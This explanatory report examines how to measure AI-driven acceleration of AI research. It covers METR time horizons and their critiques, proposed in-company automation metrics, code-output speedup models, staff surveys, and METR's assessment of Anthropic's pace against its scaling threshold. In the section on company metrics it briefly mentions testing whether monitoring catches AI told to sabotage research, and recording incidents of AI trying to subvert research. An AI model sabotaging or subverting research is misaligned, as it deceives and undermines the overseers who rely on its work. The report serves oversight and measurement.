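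METR therefore has to keep adding longer tasks, and has little time to do it. The time horizon has to double only about twice to grow from a work week (40 hours) to a work month (167 hours). At the November pace, models would reach a month-long horizon by about the middle of 2027, whereas METR's original trend pointed to 2030. To measure that horizon, METR would need some tasks that take several months.

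Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts would cost at least $32,000, and some might fail. Recruiting people may be harder than paying them, because many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Someone with ten hours a week to spare would need 16 weeks, and by then the horizon would have doubled again. METR had human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and had to estimate the rest.

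Even with unlimited money, METR would struggle to find suitable tasks. Its tasks have to be self-contained, and they shouldn't be divisible into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most months-long work involves other people, as Kwa points out, and its goals often change along the way. METR's January suite contained no tasks that required the model to go back and forth with a person. So it is unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

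Developers train their models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, so Kwa thinks it is hard to make tasks of this kind that don't overestimate performance in the real world.

There is some evidence of a large gap between performance on METR's tasks and on real work. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because METR had not measured the horizons directly, so Naam estimated them from the models' ECI scores. Company work also depends on context that METR's tasks deliberately leave out.

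A constant gap, like a constant inflation of benchmark scores, would not affect the measured pace. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. If that continues, the pace on real work is slower than the pace on the chart, though four months of data from one company are not enough to settle the question.

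### Which parts of the chart can be trusted?

The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption in October on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. The two Berkeley statisticians replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve f, which can be steep at some task lengths and flat at others, and used one β for all models:

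ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

The best-fitting curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for AI. A small improvement could therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but the same tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours needed a much larger improvement. The new curve predicted results on unseen tasks better, mostly because it corrected the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

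Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs add less information than they seem to. A model succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Running a model more often on the same tasks is therefore a poor substitute for adding new tasks.

The exponential trend holds despite this critique. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it, and METR's method cannot have built it in, because it calculates horizons without using release dates. When they rescaled the ability scores (α) from their own model and compared them with METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart seems to be a good record of how capable models are at software tasks, even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

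Errors in the human times also affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating those times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

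The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Errors that grow with task length do change the slope, but they don't matter much over the full history. METR's tasks span a range of about 10,000 to 1, or 13 doublings, so if the longest tasks were half as long as METR estimates, the range would shrink from 13 doublings to 12.

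The same error matters far more over short periods. The horizon rose from about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is two doublings. If the longest tasks were half as long as METR thinks, up to half of that rise could disappear. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because METR had estimated the length of most of the long tasks without timing people doing them.

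ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger programmers attempt the harder tasks, a bias that the public data cannot rule out. METR's times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with its times for easy ones, and the true pace would be faster than the chart shows.

None of these checks covers tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay close to a straight line beyond that length. If 40-hour and 160-hour tasks were about equally hard for AI, a slight improvement could add two doublings to the horizon and look like a sharp acceleration. If difficulty instead rose steeply with task length, steady improvement would look like a slowdown.

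The relationship is weak in some other kinds of work. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and OpenAI found that the price of freelance software jobs, a rough guide to the hours they take, did not predict whether a model could do them. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software, although METR found similar exponential trends across fields.

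### Replacing the stopwatch

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid timing people on very long tasks. The cheapest is to ask experts how long a task would take. METR already did this, or used times from its own quality checks, for 29% of its tasks. But checking whether the experts' estimates are biased still requires timing at least some people.

*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a way to estimate how long tasks take humans using the models' own results. The method first estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it. It then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours, and applies the conversion to tasks that nobody has timed. This could give a human time for every task in a large benchmark without a new study. But the conversion's accuracy depends on the human times behind it, so for month-long tasks it would rely on the relationship that Nguyen and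 Fithian doubt. And if every model fails a task, the method can show only that the task is harder than the others.

METR could instead stop using hours and publish ability scores, which Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting when the horizons are in doubt. The scores would work almost as well for finding an acceleration factor. But they would be as hard to interpret as ECI, and an official could no longer tell from them that models had gone from doing an hour's work to doing a week's.

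Kwa also mentions randomized trials, in which researchers compare how fast people work with and without AI. These trials measure time saved, which bears more directly on AI R&D automation than a time horizon does. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. To convert horizons into a research speedup, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model, checking its work and doing the rest themselves. For frontier AI research, METR would have to observe people who work inside the AI companies.

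## Signs inside a company that AI is speeding up AI research

Capability indices and time horizons come from tests of finished models, so they can show faster research only after it has produced a better model. If a company's researchers get a much better AI assistant in January, they might run more experiments that spring, use the results in a summer training run, and release the new model in the autumn. Outside testers would see the first unusual score many months after the research sped up, and would need several more releases to tell whether the pace had really increased or the score was due to chance.

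The company itself could notice much sooner. According to METR's Thomas Kwa, Anthropic's staff merged 5.8 times as much code per person into the company's codebase in the first quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. They were already using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not announce until April.

Benchmarks of AI research skills can give earlier warning, because a model may do well on them before anyone uses it widely for research. But a benchmark score doesn't show how much a model speeds up real work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research, and how this affects progress and human oversight. Most of these metrics lag too, since they record automation that has already happened, but they could still give warning before the company finishes the model that the automation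 is helping to build.

### What a company could record

Five of the metrics come from experiments. The simplest is a model's score on AI research tasks. For example, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The rise suggests that AI could take over more research work, but Anthropic does not train its real models 52 times as fast. The result also depends heavily on how much the starting program can be improved.

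Companies can also compare how well AI alone, people alone, and mixed teams perform. If AI alone did best, that would suggest people were adding little. But human participants differ in skill, so these comparisons are hard to repeat from year to year.

Compute efficiency is a more direct measure of pace. It measures how much less compute developers need to reach a given score. If a score that required 100 units of compute last year requires 50 today, efficiency has doubled. A large, sustained rise could mean that AI is finding better methods, but people may have found them instead. A company that had only bought more chips could also appear to have made a research advance, because some methods work better at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training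 runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

The other two experiments test how often a company's monitoring catches an AI system told to sabotage research, and how prone models are to misbehave. They help a company judge whether it can safely go faster, but they don't measure the pace.

Companies could track three operational metrics in day-to-day work: how researchers spend their time, defects in AI-written work, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research. Software could classify what is on researchers' screens and report how much time they spend writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI and reviewing its output. A shift from doing the work to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation, but time use also changes with a company's priorities, and the software would miss time spent thinking away from a screen. If defects became more common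 under the same level of review, AI's work would need closer oversight, unless the company had become better at finding defects.

Four organizational metrics cover money, staff, compute and rules. The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to compute:

capital share = research compute costs ÷ total research spending

The capital share of a company's research spending should rise if AI takes over work from people, but it also rises when the company trains a larger model. Suppose a company spends $600 million on research compute and $400 million on everything else, for a capital share of 60%. Adding a $400 million training run raises the share to 71% without any new automation. Knowing how much of the compute the company uses to run AI models for its own staff would help distinguish the two causes.

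A fall in the number of researchers could mean that AI is doing their work, or that the company is short of money. The number could also rise as automation advances, because each researcher becomes more valuable while some steps still need a person. Companies could also list what AI systems may do without human approval, such as starting a large training run. The list would show what the rules permit, but staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them.

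The last two metrics come from surveys, which ask staff how much AI helps them and what part it plays in major decisions.

Even with accurate records of automation, it might be hard to tell how fast research is moving. If people still have to do 10% of the work at the old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. If AI then takes over half of the remaining human work, that limit doubles to twenty, but the automated share rises only from 90% to 95%. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Code review is already such a bottleneck at Anthropic, where AI writes code faster than staff can review it.

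It is also unclear what to do when a metric rises. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that Chan and colleagues set no level at which automation becomes excessive. It argues that development should depend on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. This requirement would give a company a clearer reason to stop, but it would not measure how fast research is going.

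### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Its article gives three different baselines for this comparison: 2024, 2021–2024 and 2021–2025. The first two are nearly equivalent because output per engineer was flat until 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

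Kwa used economic models to estimate how much faster research that implies. The simplest model combines code with everything else researchers do, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable. If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83, the same gain as if every researcher worked 2.83 times as fast. With β at 30%, the speedup would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

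The simple model also makes an assumption about how well code can substitute for other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero for goods that are useless without each other, such as left and right shoes, and high for goods that can replace each other, such as butter and margarine. The simple model sets σ at 1. For other values, Kwa uses two formulas, in which g is how many times as much code a researcher writes per hour with AI:

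research speedup = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

growth in code = g^σ ÷ (research speedup)^(σ − 1)

Suppose σ is 2 and g is 4.8. The research speedup is 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 = 2.9, and code grows by a factor of 4.8² ÷ 2.9, or about 8, which matches Anthropic's figure. Kwa found the value of g that reproduces this figure for each σ.

| Elasticity (σ) | Growth in code per hour (g) | Time now spent coding | Research speedup |
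|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimated speedup hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so an eightfold rise in code requires a very large gain per hour, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day coding, and a smaller gain per hour explains the same rise.

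This stability is partly a coincidence, because the effects of σ nearly cancel when code grows about 7.4-fold. If code output grew twentyfold, Kwa's formulas would give speedups from 3.4 to 6.0 for values of σ between 0.5 and 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps rising.

The result depends most on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimated speedup fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers' finished changes were about 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, although the figure is very uncertain. If the same were true at Anthropic, useful code would have grown only 4.4-fold, and the speedup would be 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that more verbose code explains most of the increase,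 because AI was already writing most of the code when output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the baseline.

Researchers may also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing the dependencies in a project. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks the real increase in code could be closer to 2.5-fold, which would give a speedup of only 1.6 in the simple model. Kwa's central estimate of the speedup is about 2.5, which could be too low because the models leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

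Faster researchers do not speed up the whole company by the same factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

overall speedup = (researcher speedup)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If researchers worked 2.83 times as fast with the same compute, the company's research would speed up by a factor of 1.77. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had come nowhere near doubling its overall pace. Doubling the pace through AI alone would require researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. Compute is also growing, so the company's research could speed up by much more than AI alone would account for.

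### More code, but few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of other programmers, gives reason to doubt that eight times the code means nearly three times the output. It combined public data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to a program) by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

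Releases of finished software rose far less than lines of code. Quartz (2026) reported that developers produced 8.4 times as many lines of code (a 741% increase), slightly more than at Anthropic, but only 1.2 times as many releases. Under Kwa's simple model, that much more code would mean a speedup of 2.9. App stores also had moderately more new apps, but total use did not increase.

Releases are an imperfect measure of output, since each one may contain more than before, and Anthropic's researchers are not typical programmers. Still, the human bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues blame would also exist at Anthropic. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Kwa's σ is a different quantity, which measures substitution between code and other work. But if σ were also 0.25, Kwa's formulas would imply that AI made coding about 270 times as fast and that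 researchers spent less than 2% of their time on it. It would be more plausible that much of the new code was worth less than the old.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

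AI can speed up work by more than it raises the work's value. Suppose an academic spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's work went 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast, even if the website had little value. From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median gain in value was 1.4-fold to 2-fold, depending on the question's wording. On one wording, respondents estimated that the gain in value was 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027.

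These answers may not represent technical workers in general. METR recruited many participants through its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about its earlier research on this kind of overconfidence.

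In a trial in early 2025, METR gave tasks to 16 open-source developers and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools they used are now long out of date, so the slowdown doesn't apply to current ones, but the 40-point gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to distrust surveys. METR ran another trial in late 2025, but Kwa writes that developers' preference for using AI has since made such a trial impractical. METR also expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort needed to do the tasks without AI grows.

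A badly designed survey adds more errors. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. One question asked whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees could not distinguish a 1% risk from a 49% one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, also criticized how Anthropic followed up with the five people who gave higher answers. Anthropic reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the model's record since release.

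METR recommends that AI companies survey more people, ask about value instead of speed, and put the question to managers or productivity researchers. A company that repeated the same questions every quarter might learn something from the trend, as long as its staff stayed about equally overconfident.

### Testing how well models choose experiments

Code volume is a poor measure of research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of this skill on eight AI research tasks. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs all the code. Every model works with the same agent, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same agent and limits, and used the best human attempt on each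 task as the standard.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that, or 4.7 times as fast. Epoch's index (ECI) would not have revealed this change. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before the change and every 4.6 points after it, so the skill it measures began to improve much faster relative to general capability.

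But the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Both results can be true because progress tends to slow during an attempt. If the expert spends the last 20 hours on small gains, a slightly better model can match the expert's final score in half the time without ending up with a much higher score. Which measure matters more depends on whether AI progress comes mainly from reaching known kinds of improvement sooner or from finding better ones. Among 540 of the models' submissions, Jaffe and Sherburn found none with a component that was new to the research literature.

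The tasks also provide quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers each fell by about half, although the drop was not statistically significant. The similar drops gave no sign that the trend would be slower on messier problems.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problems to study, a task at which AI seems weaker. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models propose research based on the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. Proposals are hard to score because experts disagree about them. For TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred choice 77% of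 the time.

A company can also use its own records to test models' judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. When the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

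### What a company could report from its existing records

Several of these numbers require no new data collection, though the company would have to settle some definitions first.

| Number | Existing record | Work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code per person | Code repository | Fix the baseline and decide who counts as a contributor |
| Share of code written by AI | Code repository and AI tool logs | Label AI-written code consistently |
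| Capital share of research spending | Budgets and tax accounts | Separate research compute from customer use |
| Number of researchers, by team | Personnel files | Leave out product and business staff |
| What AI may do without approval | Access settings | Gather the rules from each team and keep them current |

Companies that record their staff's AI sessions could also report how often people have to correct the AI or take over from it. Anthropic already tracks this and says the rate has fallen steadily for a year. On the company's most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. However, another Claude model judges success, and the mix of tasks can change.

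Measuring time use, defects and attempted sabotage would mostly require new software, and every new trial needs participants. A company could start a staff survey almost immediately, but would have to repeat it to see a trend.

Outsiders would need a way to check the figures, because a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention. It might also refuse to publish them, since spending and staffing reveal a lot about strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Totals would protect companies' secrets but could hide an acceleration at a single company.

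All the numbers in the table describe how a company does research, not how fast the research advances. METR recommended that Anthropic also track algorithmic efficiency and its spending on research inputs. The spending is already in the company's accounts. Measuring efficiency fully may require extra training runs, but Chan and colleagues think even incomplete estimates from past runs would be useful.

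## An outside assessment of the pace at one company

In August 2026, Anthropic began showing METR internal records of a kind that outsiders usually cannot check. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

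### What Anthropic let METR see

The work ran from August 12 to October 29, a little over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units of text by which companies meter the use of their models), and METR used most of them for data analysis. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and receives access and tokens from several of the companies it evaluates.

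*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access unprecedented. The access covered pretraining (learning from vast amounts of text) and reinforcement learning (practicing tasks and getting rewards for success), the two main stages of training. METR saw how much compute each stage used and how unreleased models scored on benchmarks. It also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up the company's work, and forecasts for a future model.

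Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates were some of the most useful data because they let METR place released and unreleased models on the same timeline, so that a change in how long Anthropic held its models back would not be mistaken for a change of pace.

METR's access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them. That may change, because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two weeks before the assessment ended, announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks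 in Anthropic's offices.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

### How much faster?

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On METR's chart, dprkay reads the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

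The interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the acceleration factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption determines how far apart the hardest tasks lie on the scale, and therefore how far the newest models score above older ones. Stretching the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster, and compressing it can make the acceleration almost disappear.

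The set of tests behind the scores also changes. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches. The blog post *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* infers from small shifts in the other models' scores that Anthropic had recalculated them all on the smaller set.

Including scores from unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal scores make that argument hard to maintain, but they do not exclude a jump followed by a more modest acceleration. dprkay estimated a 1.63-fold change in slope after a Mythos jump, and a 1.69-fold change when the new slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to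 allow time for the model to affect research. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has reached 2 times only recently.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. A company that starts late and catches up can double its pace without doubling the pace of the frontier. For a government that wants to pace the whole frontier, 1.4 is the more relevant number, although comparable internal data from other companies is lacking.

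METR's overall judgment was broader than any of these fits. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks (those with clear instructions and gradable results), but METR would not have been surprised if the factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The judgment also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers cannot reconstruct it from the AECI chart.

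Outsiders could not get even a range that wide from public data. The first hint of a new acceleration in Epoch's scores came with Claude Fable 5.2, which was released four days after METR's report.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. This finding is much weaker than the change in slope, which anyone can calculate from the scores and dates. To estimate AI's share, METR had to judge how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

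METR first looked for other causes. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to scale up training compute faster. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but that AI explained most of the faster pace a year later. The 80% is therefore an estimate for October 2026, not an average for the whole year.

Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Staff also described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of training. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay noticed that a third favored an explanation that the report redacts, identifying it only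 as a factor other than AI.

Employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, reporting that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

One way to check the attribution is to ask how much AI would have to help researchers in order to double the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this with a simple model in which capability is the product of training compute and the efficiency of a company's methods. The growth rates of the two add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double:

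required speedup in methods = 2 + (growth rate of compute ÷ old growth rate of methods)

If compute previously grew half as fast as methods, the required speedup in methods is 2.5, and if the two grew equally fast, it is 3. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

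Cotra calls the figure very uncertain but notes that it agrees well with the employees' estimate of 12. The match is weak support for the figure, given how employees arrived at their number and how much people tend to overestimate AI's help. Kwa's central estimate for early 2026, based on Anthropic's code output, was only 2.5. Models have improved since then, but the gap is large. If researchers are working only three or four times as fast, Cotra's model implies that either the pace has not doubled or something besides AI contributed substantially.

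Experiment compute is one candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can run many more experiments without training its final models on more chips. If labor and research compute grow in proportion, labor gets 55% of the credit under Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli uses. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% gives AI a 44% share, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

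Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI made them more useful, one could also credit AI with the chips' contribution. The distinction still matters for policy, because a regulator could slow this kind of progress by limiting research compute, which is what Tadepalli's analysis favors.

Davidson (2026) adds in *Updates from METR report* that some progress may have become easier, for instance because reinforcement learning opened up new ways to improve models. In that case, the same research effort would have produced larger gains even if AI had done none of the research. Davidson still accepts that AI has greatly increased the amount of research labor.

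### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's paraphrase of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

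In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast as without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The private version of the report, which METR read, was even less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below 2, and the company considered the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

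Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but a reader of the public report could easily have thought that Anthropic was well below the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR had criticized the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

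In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of dramatic acceleration. Cotra read the policy alongside METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Whether Cotra is right depends partly on how much of the doubling must come from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's estimates that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Raising the acceleration factor to the power of AI's share gives the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The table applies this formula to other values.

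| Present pace relative to earlier pace | AI's share of the acceleration | Speedup due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 80% | 1.2 |
| 2 (METR's central judgment) | 80% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 50% (just above Tadepalli's estimate) | 1.4 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 80% | 2.4 |

By METR's central estimates, Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, but AI alone would not have doubled it. Anthropic's "not yet twice" in August compared research with and without AI, while METR's "about twice" compared the present pace with the past one, so both can be true. As Cotra paraphrases the policy, total progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause. METR's central estimates would meet that condition, but would not meet one that required AI to account for the whole doubling.

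The baseline is also a problem. METR compared the recent rate with a 19-month average, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 may exaggerate the later increase. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which would be higher than the average if Anthropic had a faster period before AI contributed much. The company could then have doubled its pace by METR's measure and still be below its own threshold. Such a threshold needs fixed baseline dates, a named index and a rule for dividing the credit. Without them, a company and its critics can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

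### Checking an assessment without its evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. His argument is somewhat persuasive, since a detailed account of how AI doubled one company's pace could help its competitors do the same.

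But METR could publish only a minority of its best evidence, although it could state its main conclusions freely. This falls well short of what Anthropic described in October, when it presented evaluators as a way to give the public both evidence and reasoned conclusions about risks that the company could not fully explain itself. METR included a table describing what it could and could not discuss, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine METR's reasons for expecting that nothing obvious will stop the acceleration.

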